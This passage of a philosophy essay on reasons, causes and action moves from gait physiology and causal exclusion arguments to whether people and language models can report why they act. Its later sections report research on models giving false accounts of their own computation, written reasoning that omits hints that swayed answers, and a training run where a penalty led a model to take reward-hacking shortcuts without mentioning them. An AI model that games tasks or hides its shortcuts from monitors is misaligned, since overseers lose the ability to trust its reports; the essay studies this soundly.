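Nobody can repeat Graham Brown's experiment on a person, and *Towards Effective Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces Dedicated to Gait Rehabilitation Systems* (2013) describes the evidence for a human pattern generator as only indirect. Some of it comes from newborns, who make stepping movements when held upright with their feet on a surface, even those born without most of their brain. Dominici, Ivanenko and colleagues (2011), in *Locomotor primitives in newborn babies and their development*, recorded the activity of many muscles in stepping newborns, toddlers, preschool children and adults. They looked for a few basic patterns that could reproduce the recordings when combined in different proportions.

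Two patterns were enough for the newborns, one for when the leg supports the body and one for when it swings. Toddlers taking their first independent steps had the same two, plus two more that coincided with the foot landing and lifting off. Adults also had four, and the patterns of preschool children fell between those of toddlers and adults. Development seems to keep the old patterns and add to them, though researchers had often assumed that new patterns replace the newborn's.

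The team found almost the same two patterns in newborn rats as in newborn babies. According to *Evolutionary and Developmental Modules* (Lacquaniti, Ivanenko and colleagues, 2013), adult rats, cats, macaques and guineafowl had four patterns, which closely resembled those of toddlers. The toddlers' patterns were more like those of these animals than those of adult humans.

The later paper *Distinct locomotor precursors in newborn babies* reports that newborns use more patterns when they kick than when they step, so walking may not develop from stepping alone. None of these studies recorded dogs, and similar muscle activity does not prove that the same neurons produce it. Lacquaniti and colleagues point to closely related types of spinal neuron in lampreys, zebrafish and mice, but they can't rule out that different species developed similar patterns separately. Still, it is reasonable to expect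 the woman and her dog to produce their steps in broadly similar ways.

Some features of human walking are special to people. Adults walk upright on nearly straight legs and put the heel down well ahead of the body, and their muscles work in shorter bursts. People also seem to depend more on the brain to walk. Four-legged mammals can produce a basic stepping rhythm without it, whereas damage to the cortex can severely impair human walking. *Changes in corticospinal excitability in response to mediolateral gait instability* (2025) attributes this difference to the greater difficulty of balancing on two legs.

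None of this explains why the woman's walk needs a second kind of explanation. Her gait would be the same if she had gone out for exercise instead of an errand, and a guineafowl also balances on two legs but does not go on errands. A child's muscle patterns do change while she is learning to give reasons, but the demands of upright walking seem to explain that change, so a defender of the transformative view could not use it as evidence.

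A causal theorist will therefore look for the difference in whatever starts and steers the spinal circuits. For the woman this includes a belief about a prescription, and for the dog perhaps only the sight of its bowl. Anscombe would not look for the difference anywhere in this causal chain. The causal theorist's answer also raises a problem, because there are only more neurons upstream of the spinal cord. If they fully explain why the woman's legs move, her belief may have no causal role.

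### Malcolm's argument

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, imagined a complete theory of the nervous system that would explain every human movement not caused by an outside force, including those of a person walking to a shop. Under its laws, an organism of a certain structure would make a certain movement whenever it was in a certain neural state. The laws would contain no reference to aims or intentions. He called the view that such a theory is true "mechanism". His argument applies to the woman as follows.

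1. If mechanism is true, the state of her nervous system is sufficient for every movement of her legs.
2. Her legs would then have moved in exactly the same way even if she had not intended to get the medicine.
3. One thing causes another only if the other would not have happened without it.

Conclusion: her intention did not cause her legs to move, and "to get the medicine" does not explain why they moved.

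Malcolm thinks explanations by purpose cannot survive as rough versions of neural ones, though some everyday explanations can survive alongside more basic ones. People still say that someone is hungry because she has missed lunch, even though a chemical change in her tissues is the more basic cause. It is just a fact about bodies that going without food causes hunger, so this fact can depend on others. But like Melden and von Wright, Malcolm sees a logical connection between aims and actions. He thinks the meanings of the words make it true that a person with an aim and nothing in her way takes the steps she believes necessary. On his view, a law about neurons could neither support nor refute this principle. If mechanism were true, the principle would apply to nobody, because nobody would have any aims or beliefs.

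Malcolm then argues that, paradoxically, if mechanism is true, nobody can assert that it is, because asserting something is doing something intentionally. Nor could anyone have reasons for accepting it. I can't truthfully assert that I am unconscious either, but someone else can assert it of me, whereas nobody could assert a true mechanism. Malcolm doesn't think this shows that mechanism is false, since the world might have contained only creatures without intentions. In a postscript he also admits that he has not proved the two kinds of explanation incompatible, and hopes that someone will write a convincing defence of their compatibility.

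The mistake seems to be in step 2. Heavy rain is sufficient to wet the pavement, but it doesn't follow that the pavement would have been wet even without rain, because there can't be heavy rain without rain. Similarly, perhaps the woman, with her past and her surroundings, could not have been in that neural state without intending to get the medicine. Malcolm objects to the theory that an intention is identical with a neural state, because he thinks it makes no sense to look for an intention's location in the brain. But the reply given here requires only that her intention depend on physical facts, not that it be identical with one.

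One of Malcolm's own examples shows the mistake in his argument. A boy runs after a ball, and a technician predicts every movement of his limbs from his neural states, without considering where the ball is. But if the ball bounced to the left, the boy would see it, his neural states would change, and he would turn left too. Malcolm also imagines that the technician controls the boy's movements. If the technician made him run straight ahead wherever the ball went, we could rightly deny that he was chasing it. In an ordinary chase the boy follows the ball, and a complete explanation of his nervous system would help to show how he does so.

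### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed a stronger argument, which applies even if the woman's wish depends on her neurons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* credits Malcolm with introducing the modern form of the principle behind Kim's argument and sets out the four claims that generate the problem. Together, the four claims give this argument.

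1. Suppose that the woman's wish for the medicine caused her legs to move.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so some physical state of her body was sufficient for the movement.
3. Her wish depends on this physical state but is distinct from it.
4. An event with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless two independent causes happen to coincide, as when a dropped match and a stroke of lightning both set fire to a house.
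5. Her wish and the physical state are not independent in this way.

Conclusion: the physical state excludes her wish as a cause, which contradicts the supposition in step 1.

Philosophers have challenged every part of this argument. Some accept that mental states cause no behaviour. Dualists who follow Descartes deny that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, but physics counts against them. Descartes believed that the total amount of motion stays the same but that the mind could change a body's direction. Leibniz replied that momentum, which includes direction, is also conserved, so the mind could not change a body's direction either.

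Others reject step 3 and identify the wish with a physical state. The usual objection is that the same mental state can have different physical bases. A person and a shark may both be hungry for fish, although different neural activity underlies their hunger. Davidson's anomalous monism holds that the wish and the neural event are one event, but leaves open which of that event's features moved her legs. The remaining option is to reject step 4, which requires an account of what causes are.

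### What makes a difference to her route

In an example from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else sees a crimson target and pecks it. The target's being crimson was sufficient for the pecking, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet one, so it is more accurate to say that it pecked because the target was red.

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn this idea into a test. One property makes a difference to another if it meets two conditions:

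- *With the cause:* in every relevantly similar situation where the cause is present, so is the effect.
- *Without the cause:* in every relevantly similar situation where the cause is absent, so is the effect.

If B stands for the woman's belief that the Mill Street pharmacy is open and M for her walking down Mill Street, the two conditions are B □→ M and not-B □→ not-M, where □→ means "if this were so, that would be so". On David Lewis's standard theory of such conditionals, B □→ M is true whenever B and M are both true. List and Menzies change this rule so that B □→ M, the "with" condition, also covers situations that differ slightly from the actual one.

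Suppose the woman can go to a pharmacy on Mill Street or to one on Station Road that stays open late. Suppose also that any of three patterns of neural firing could carry her belief that the Mill Street shop is open, and either of two others the belief that it is shut. The table shows what would happen if a scientist changed these things one at a time.

| Change | Her belief about Mill Street | Neural pattern | Her route |
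|---|---|---|---|
| None | Open | A | Mill Street |
| Different neurons, same belief | Open | B | Mill Street |
| Different neurons, same belief | Open | C | Mill Street |
| Different belief | Shut | D | Station Road |
| Different belief, other neurons | Shut | E | Station Road |

Her belief meets both conditions, since she takes Mill Street whenever she thinks the shop is open and never when she thinks it is shut. Pattern A meets only the "with" condition. It is sufficient for the walk down Mill Street, but without it she might have had pattern B and gone the same way. So the belief, not pattern A, made the difference to her route. List and Menzies conclude that in such cases the mental cause excludes the neural one, the reverse of what Kim expected.

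The five patterns are invented, but something similar seems to happen in monkeys. The philosopher of science James Woodward discusses work by Richard Andersen's team, which recorded neurons in an area of the monkey brain that encodes plans to reach for things. A computer program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5 per cent of the time. Many different sequences of firing can give the same average rate. If only the rate matters, the exact sequence is irrelevant, like the shade of red in Yablo's example.

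The result depends on what the brain is like. If the slightest change in pattern A would have made the woman think the shop was shut, then pattern A would also have met the "without" condition, and both it and the belief would have been causes. List and Menzies accept this and conclude that we need experiments, not analysis of the word "cause", to find out when one cause excludes another. In *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, Weslake separates two principles that are easy to confuse. The first is that a sufficient neural cause excludes any mental cause that depends on it, and the pigeon example is a good reason to reject the equivalent claim about colours. The second is only that a mental property and the neural property it depends on can't both cause the same behaviour, which may be true in some cases and false in others.

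Kim's defenders have two replies. One draws on the interventionist theory of causation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes Woodward's version, in which a direct cause must make its difference while everything else stays fixed. Nobody could change the woman's belief while keeping all her neurons fixed, so supporters of the difference-making reply have to let the neurons that carry the belief change with it. Kim's defenders may think this just assumes that the belief is a cause. But the pigeon example needs the same allowance, because nobody can change a target from red to blue and leave it crimson, and we don't conclude that its being red is irrelevant to the pecking.

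The other reply is that a cause must produce its effect, and only neurons can make muscles contract. This may be right about the exact angle of her left knee at 5.41, which could well depend on the detailed firing pattern. Her belief about the pharmacy is far too general to explain that angle, but it explains her choice of street better than the firing pattern does.

So difference-making answers Kim well, but it doesn't explain what makes a mental cause a reason. The fear that loosened the grip of Davidson's climber made a difference to whether he held on, but it was not his reason for letting go. Seeing food in its bowl also makes a difference to where the dog walks, whichever neurons are involved. The table therefore can't show whether the dog has reasons, or how its reasons would differ from the woman's.

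### Two questions about one walk

Non-causalists reply to Malcolm and Kim that the two accounts do not compete because they answer different questions. Melden called causal factors "wholly irrelevant" to understanding actions. On his view, physiology explains why the woman's legs moved, and her reasons explain why she went to the pharmacy. Anscombe's distinction between the inquiries has a similar result, because even a complete list of what made the woman's muscles contract could not rule out that she walked with an aim. On the reading in *G. E. M. Anscombe and the Problem of Consciousness*, if a physiologist claimed that only what he studies is physical, Anscombe would regard him as helping to fix the meaning of "physical", not as discovering something about the woman.

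Malcolm knew this reply and did not accept it. He agreed that the two explanations use different concepts and, in a sense, explain different things, but he asked whether they are independent when both concern the same man climbing the same ladder. Campbell and Moore (2009) also argue in *On Kim's exclusion principle* that no standard version of this reply entirely succeeds against Kim.

Melden's version seems too strong. If the woman is going to the pharmacy to get the medicine, she would normally turn back on learning that it had sold out, and her legs would have to turn with her. If physiologists discovered that her legs would have carried her down Mill Street whatever she learned, we would have to withdraw the claim that she was walking there for the medicine. So a discovery about her nerves and muscles could count against an explanation by reasons, which would be impossible if the two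 were irrelevant to each other. Anscombe's followers can accept this as long as they add that "to get the medicine" is not itself a statement about how her legs would respond, though it would not be true of her if her legs didn't respond.

The causal and non-causal replies both allow physiology to be complete, and both deny that a sufficient neural cause of the woman's leg movements makes her reasons irrelevant. Both also distinguish the exact movement of her knee from her going to the pharmacy. They disagree about whether "because she thought it was open" gives a cause of her going. List and Menzies can say that it does, because her route depended on that belief.

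A non-causalist who denies this must explain in some other way why the two explanations fit together so well. Whenever the woman has a good reason to cross the road and acts on it, her neurons send the signals that take her across, and this can hardly be a coincidence. Part of the explanation must be historical, since she has spent years learning to read signs and find her way about, which has changed her nervous system. But a historical explanation must also mention causes, and it will not tell us which of her two reasons, the medicine or the exercise, she acted on today.

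## Whether people and language models can say why they acted

We can easily find out whether the woman went out for the medicine or for the exercise by asking her. If she answers "For the medicine", most people will think that settles it. Anscombe treats this kind of answer as special because she thinks the woman knows what she is doing, and what for, without observing herself. Davidson holds that the medicine was her reason only if wanting it caused the walk. People are often wrong about causes, including causes in their own minds, so on his view her answer could be sincere but false. The dog can't answer, but a language model can produce an answer, and researchers can sometimes compare it with the computation that produced the model's behaviour. Nobody can yet do this in the same detail for a person.

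### People who give the wrong reason

*Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), presents the best-known evidence against trusting people's explanations of their own actions. In one of their studies, researchers posing as market researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings at a store and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right, and only 12 per cent chose the one on the far left. When asked why, people mentioned qualities such as the knit or sheerness. Nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

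Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. They thought people explain a choice using common ideas about what usually leads to such choices. As evidence, they reported that outsiders who had only heard a description of a situation often gave the same explanations as the people who had been in it. If people had a special way of knowing their own reasons, their explanations should be better than a stranger's guess.

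Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found a stranger kind of mistake, which they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, they then handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons for the choice, but three times per participant they used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed no more than 26 per cent of these swaps. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made. One man gave as his reason that he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

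Similar cases occur among split-brain patients, whose surgeons have cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain to control severe epilepsy. If a researcher briefly shows such a patient a picture to the left of where he is looking, only the right half of his brain receives it, and in most patients only the left half can speak. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a snowy scene to the right half of one patient's brain and a chicken's claw to the left half. Asked to choose related pictures, he picked a shovel with his left hand, which the right half controls, and a chicken with his right hand. He explained that the chicken went with the claw and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

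Gazzaniga also reports flashing the word "walk" to the right half of a patient's brain. The patient got up and began to leave. When the researchers asked where he was going, he said he was going into the house to get a Coke.

Critics have questioned how much these studies show. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had tested their participants unfairly. The effect of position on the choice of stockings shows only in a comparison of many shoppers, and each shopper had made only one choice. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that reports are much more reliable when people think aloud during a task and describe what they are attending to. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with the faces, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants describe how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected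 80 per cent of the swaps. The split-brain reports concern very few people, and the speaking half of the brain had no access to the instruction that had prompted the action.

The choices in these experiments also mattered little to the people who made them, and the options often differed little. The woman, by contrast, has been thinking about the medicine since noon and has the prescription in her bag. The experiments show that people can give false reasons without noticing any difference from giving true ones, but not how often this happens when someone has planned what she is doing.

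### Stating an aim and reporting a cause

Anscombe's followers can object that the experimenters asked for reasons but judged the answers as if they had asked for causes. In section 16 of *Intention*, quoted in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*, Anscombe says that "Why?" does not have her special sense if the answer gives evidence or states a cause, even a mental one. A shopper who mentions the finer knit is saying what she liked about the stockings, not offering a theory of what went on in her head, so the effect of position doesn't contradict her.

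The strength of this reply depends on whether the shopper had the knit in mind when she chose, which the study didn't measure. Perhaps shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right, and the last pair seemed finer because it was the last. If so, the shopper did choose that pair for its knit, and she was wrong only about the knit itself and why it impressed her. But she may have picked the pair on the right and thought of the knit only when the researcher asked. In that case the knit was not a reason she acted on, so it doesn't help to say that she was stating a reason and not a cause.

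The man who liked earrings is harder to defend, because he had chosen the other woman. An Anscombean can reply that he was answering a question about the past. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* notes that Anscombe deliberately asks "Why are you doing that?", in the present tense, and that asking why someone did something also involves memory. The man had finished choosing, and had only his memory and the photograph in his hand to go on. This defence is fair, but it narrows Anscombe's claim more than we might want, because when we ask people for their reasons, in court or in a quarrel, we usually want to know about something they have already done.

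The split-brain patient who got up to leave is a better test because he was answering a question about the present. If he carries on to the house, opens the fridge, and would have turned back had someone told him there was no Coke, then he really is going to get a Coke, and he knows it without observing himself. His answer seems to have given him an aim that he didn't have when he stood up. Anscombe could accept this, since she adopts Aquinas's idea that practical knowledge is the cause of what it understands. But he still stood up because of a word that never reached the speaking half of his brain, not to get a Coke.

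So a person may have considerable authority about what she is now trying to do and much less about what made her start. The woman's present aim is normally also the reason she got up, because she decided to fetch the medicine before she left her chair. But if she had got up out of restlessness and thought of the medicine only at the door, "I am fetching my father's medicine" would still be true on Mill Street, while "That is why I got up" would be false. A person can also be sincerely wrong about his present aim, as Adrian is when he gives Betty money in order to look generous.

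### How a language model added 36 and 59

With a language model, researchers can examine the process that the answer is supposed to describe. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models. The researchers broke the network's activity down into "features", patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features increase or reduce others. When asked for 36 + 59 in one word, the model correctly answered 95, and the researchers found that it used two main paths in parallel.

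1. The approximate path combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and produced a sum of about 92.
2. The other path ignored the size of the numbers. It combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and produced a sum ending in 5.
3. The model then combined the two results. The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is much the closer.

The user then asked how the model had got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers had found a different method inside the model.

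Identifying a feature for "6 plus 9" doesn't prove that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that finding information in a network's activity shows only a correlation, and that researchers have to change the activity to find out whether the information affects the output. The Anthropic team did this with a list of academic references, where the model was using the same feature to work out a year of publication. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, so the feature does help to determine the last digit. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. Part of the process may therefore be undiscovered, but this gives no reason to think that the model was carrying a 1.

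Anthropic attributes the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations people had written, but it had to develop its own way of adding, which those explanations didn't describe. Nisbett and Wilson said something similar about the shoppers, who also seemed to borrow explanations already in common use. Other models may add differently. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that represents numbers as positions on circles and also works out which month comes six months after August. Llama would probably also be wrong if it said that it carried the 1.

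An Anscombean cannot defend the model as she defended the shopper, because the model's reply was false as an account of what happened. The user asked how the model had got its answer, and it described, in the past tense, steps it had not taken. The account of carrying does justify the answer, and anyone who doubted that 36 + 59 is 95 could use it as a check. A person who knows by heart that seven eights are 56 may likewise explain how to work it out if asked how she got it.

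The model's reply was wrong about the method, but right that the task was to add 36 and 59. Anscombe never claimed that agents know the processes by which they act, and her man at the pump needn't know anything about his nerve fibres. The model's error about its method is therefore only weak evidence against its account of its reasons. We would have better evidence if the model had left out something that influenced its answer and that it could have given as a reason.

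### How often written reasoning mentions what swayed the answer

Researchers look for such omissions in models' written reasoning. A model writes this reasoning before it answers, unlike its explanation of the sum. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the text can be part of the computation, because the model then uses what it has written. In that case, the text is more like the figures someone jots down during long division than the shopper's explanation.

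The steps a language model writes down don't always match how it reached its answer. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64, they found features inside the model that matched the step it wrote down. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. When the user suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from that answer to the steps it wrote down. For example, if the last step is to multiply the cosine by 5 and the user has suggested 4, a model can write that the cosine is 0.8 so that the last step gives 4.

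To measure how often models leave out what influenced their answers, researchers put a hint into a multiple-choice question. They might add that a professor thinks the answer is C, or include the answer in data attached to the question. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably changed the answer. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models with six types of hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six types to test twelve models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each type, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them.

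| Model | Study | Changed answers where the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of the twelve) | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of the twelve) | Young | 89.9% |

A model's training and family predicted its score better than its size did. The models also acknowledged more of the hints that suggested an answer the user or an expert favoured (53.9 per cent) than of those that appealed to consistency (35.5 per cent).

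These percentages are inexact because somebody has to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about what the user or an expert favoured, two of the methods agreed barely more often than by chance. The large differences between models are probably real, but a difference of five points is weak evidence that two models differ.

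Young also searched for keywords and found that about 87.5 per cent of the written reasoning acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. He suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. He may be right, but a simpler explanation is that final answers are short and the user asked only which option was correct, not what led to the choice. A keyword search could also count reasoning that mentions a hint only to dismiss it.

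It is harder to excuse a model for leaving out a hint than to excuse the shopper for leaving out the position of the stockings. Being on the right is no reason to prefer a pair of stockings, so we wouldn't expect her to mention it when asked for her reasons. But a professor's opinion that the answer is C is a reason to choose C. The hint could have been both a reason for the model's answer and a cause of it, so the experimenters aren't asking for a cause where the model has offered a reason. If a model chose C because of the professor's opinion and then justified the answer with chemistry, it gave the wrong reason in Anscombe's sense as well as in Davidson's.

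Models may also mention some influences far more readily than others. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A single honesty rate for a model would hide such a difference. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI have argued that written reasoning can be very useful for catching misbehaviour even when it is an incomplete record of the computation. People who investigate incidents with AI systems do look for admissions of misbehaviour in it.

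### A training run that made shortcuts harder to see

Developers can unintentionally change how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Training often involves scoring each of a model's attempts at a task and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes a model gets a high score by reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results.

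In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any model the company released, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. By the end of the run, words associated with hacking had become 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions had increased by 26 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning might have thought that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

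Google compared this with a similar run in which it had stopped basing the penalty on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the fall. Since the run was small, the same penalty might have a larger or smaller effect on a full-sized model. We should still expect the effect to go in the same direction. If a model loses points for a shortcut only when the text mentions it, the model can avoid the loss by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and not mentioning it lets the model keep the points the shortcut earns.

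The model may not have intended to hide anything. Training strengthened whatever scored well, and shortcuts scored better when the model didn't mention them. People can learn to leave things out in a similar way. Adrian is a closer comparison than the shoppers, because nobody would have punished the shoppers for mentioning the position of the stockings. If Adrian's friends think less of him when he admits to showing off, he has a good reason to stop admitting it, and in time he may also stop noticing that he does it.

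According to a passage quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, Google avoids training its models directly against the programs that monitor their reasoning, and urges other companies to preserve the value of that reasoning as well. But developers can easily train against reasoning by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several cases at Anthropic. Redwood argues that these cases make the reasoning of current models harder to trust as evidence of intent. Developers may also use those models to start off the reasoning of later ones, which could then partly inherit the problem. Redwood adds that preserving written reasoning had not been a priority for Anthropic because little of the company's own safety case relied on it.

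Before the Google run, written reasoning that mentioned a shortcut was fairly good evidence that the model had taken one, and the lack of a mention was some evidence that it hadn't. After the run, the lack of a mention was much weaker evidence. So how far we can rely on a model's account of itself depends partly on what its developers have rewarded, which we can't learn from the account.

### Tests of whether a model can detect its own states

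The studies of hints test only what a model mentions. To test what it could detect if asked, researchers need to know the model's internal state independently of what it writes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this by creating the state himself. He recorded the activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in the network. He then added this pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

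At the most effective injection strength, the best model he tested, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It hardly ever reported an injected thought when there was none. For the capital letters, it wrote that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. In the successful trials, it reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept. It therefore can't have worked out from its own text that something had happened, as a model could do later, because an injected concept soon affects what the model writes.

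This is evidence that some reports depend on the state they describe and don't merely repeat what people tend to say about themselves. But the model missed about four injections in five even in the best conditions, which is evidence that most such states go unreported. The injected states are also unnatural, and a model that sometimes detects a disturbance in its activity may still be unable to identify which of two ordinary considerations led to its answer.

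In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) write that language models can sometimes report the strategies they use, but at other times seem unable to recognise them. Using a method from neuroscience in which people learn to control a signal from their own brain, they found that models could learn to report and control only a small part of their internal activity.

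Another test is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. Nisbett and Wilson thought people fail this test. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about what it would do in imaginary situations, such as whether its answer to a certain question would begin with a vowel. They also trained a second model on the record of the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better than the second model did, which suggests that it was using something besides that record. But it had this advantage only on simple tasks, and lost it on more complicated ones, such as writing a story.

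Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage when they asked 21 models about grammar and compared each model's stated opinion of a sentence with the probability it gave that sentence. A model's opinions predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. The two results are compatible, because Binder's team had trained their models to predict themselves and Song's team had not. Together they suggest that a model may or may not acquire this kind of self-knowledge, and that speaking fluently in the first person doesn't guarantee it.

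### Practical knowledge or observing oneself?

Detecting a state inside oneself is a kind of observation, so Lindsey's injection test is a good test of self-observation. On Anscombe's account, though, the woman knows where she is going without observing her own mind. Even a model that detected every injected thought might therefore lack practical knowledge, and a model with practical knowledge might lack self-observation.

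Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to her question. He forced an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that it was an accident. But when he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. The text was the same in both cases, so the model doesn't rely only on rereading it to decide whether it meant a word. It seems to compare the word with what its earlier activity had prepared it to write.

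People ordinarily do something similar after a slip of the tongue, and in both cases the word produced differs from the one that was about to be produced. But the model is answering a question about the past, and checking an output against an earlier state is still a way of finding something out. The experiment also shows how the model can be deceived. Like Johansson's participants, it explained a choice it had not made, although here the experimenter had altered the model's internal record as well as the result.

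The way models write verse is better evidence of something like an intention. Anthropic gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before Claude started the second line, "rabbit" was already active in the model as a possible rhyme, and Claude then wrote a line ending in that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", although this spoiled the rhyme. The planned word shapes the words before it, much as the pharmacy shapes the woman's route. These results show that the model can aim at something, but they don't show that it can report what it is aiming at.

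Anscombe's shopping list, which the shopper's purchases have to match, gives us a more direct comparison. An AI agent renewing the father's prescription may write that it is going to open the pharmacy's website, and then produce the command. If the wrong page loads, the agent will usually try again rather than revise its statement, just as the shopper would correct the purchases rather than the list. Like the list, the statement also comes before the action and helps to bring it about.

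This is the closest resemblance to practical knowledge in the evidence so far. But the woman's aim and her statement of it normally come from the same decision, and a model's may not. The studies of hints show that a model's statement can point to one answer while something it hasn't mentioned decides the answer it gives. Similarly, a shopper who carried a list but bought whatever his neighbour bought would not know what he was doing by reading the list, even on days when it matched his purchases. Researchers have to check case by case whether an agent's written aim guides its behaviour, for example by changing the aim and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it.

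Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, think no such test could succeed. They take their conditions for intentional action from John Schwenkler's reading of Anscombe, on which the agent must know without observation both what she is doing and why. They add that giving reasons takes place between people who recognise each other as conscious and can question each other's answers. In their view, an AI system's explanations only simulate giving reasons, however convincing they are.

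Zhang and Varshney are right that reasons belong to a practice. When the woman tells the neighbour why she is walking, he can object that the shop has sold out, and she will then have to change her plan or her answer. But an AI agent can also respond to that objection, by looking for another pharmacy. Zhang and Varshney think it lacks consciousness, which Schwenkler's conditions don't mention. They need a separate argument that reasons require consciousness and that these systems don't have it. Without one, the evidence leaves a narrower doubt about whether language models know their reasons. Anscombe thought we can speak of knowledge only where there is a difference between knowing and merely thinking that one knows. For the woman, the difference appears when she turns left towards her office by mistake and corrects herself. A language model can correct its actions in the same way, but so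 far researchers, rather than the model, have usually noticed when its account of its reasons is false.

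## Describing and explaining what AI systems do

A four-legged robot patrols a warehouse and walks to its charger when its battery runs low. A programmer asks an AI agent to fix a program that prints the wrong date on invoices. The agent reads the code, changes a line, runs the program, finds that the date is still wrong and tries something else. An engineer could in principle trace each of the robot's leg movements to its sensors and motors, and each of the agent's commands to arithmetic in a neural network. Most people would still say that the robot is going to its charger and that the agent is fixing the program.

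Philosophers would disagree about how seriously to take these descriptions. The robot may walk across the floor or a worker may drag it, a contrast that parallels Steward's example of the spider on strings. But she would probably not count the robot as an agent, because its program and sensor readings seem to fix every step. Bennett would ask how much of the behaviour the supposed goal unites. If a single rule sends the robot back whenever its battery falls below 15 per cent, "it wants to recharge" adds nothing to the rule. The coding agent meets his standard better, because it may search the documentation, write a test or rewrite a function, and these actions have in common only that they help to get the date right.

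The agent can also answer Anscombe's question. When asked why it is opening a file, it may reply that it is looking for the code that formats dates so that it can fix the invoices. The robot can't answer, but neither can the stalking cat. Davidson would deny that the robot has beliefs because it has no language. He couldn't deny the agent beliefs for that reason, but he would ask whether anything like a desire to correct the date caused the changes it made.

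The agent is most awkward for the transformative view. It produces what looks like reasoning, but it has no animal perception or desire for reason to transform. A defender of the view who concludes that it can't be a rational agent at all needs a separate argument about machines, because that conclusion doesn't follow from an account of what reason does in animals.

### A definition of intention for machines

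Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that researchers can apply without first settling what kind of mind a machine has. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it had that outcome been guaranteed. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. Here the definition agrees with Anscombe against Sidgwick, who counted every foreseen consequence as intended.

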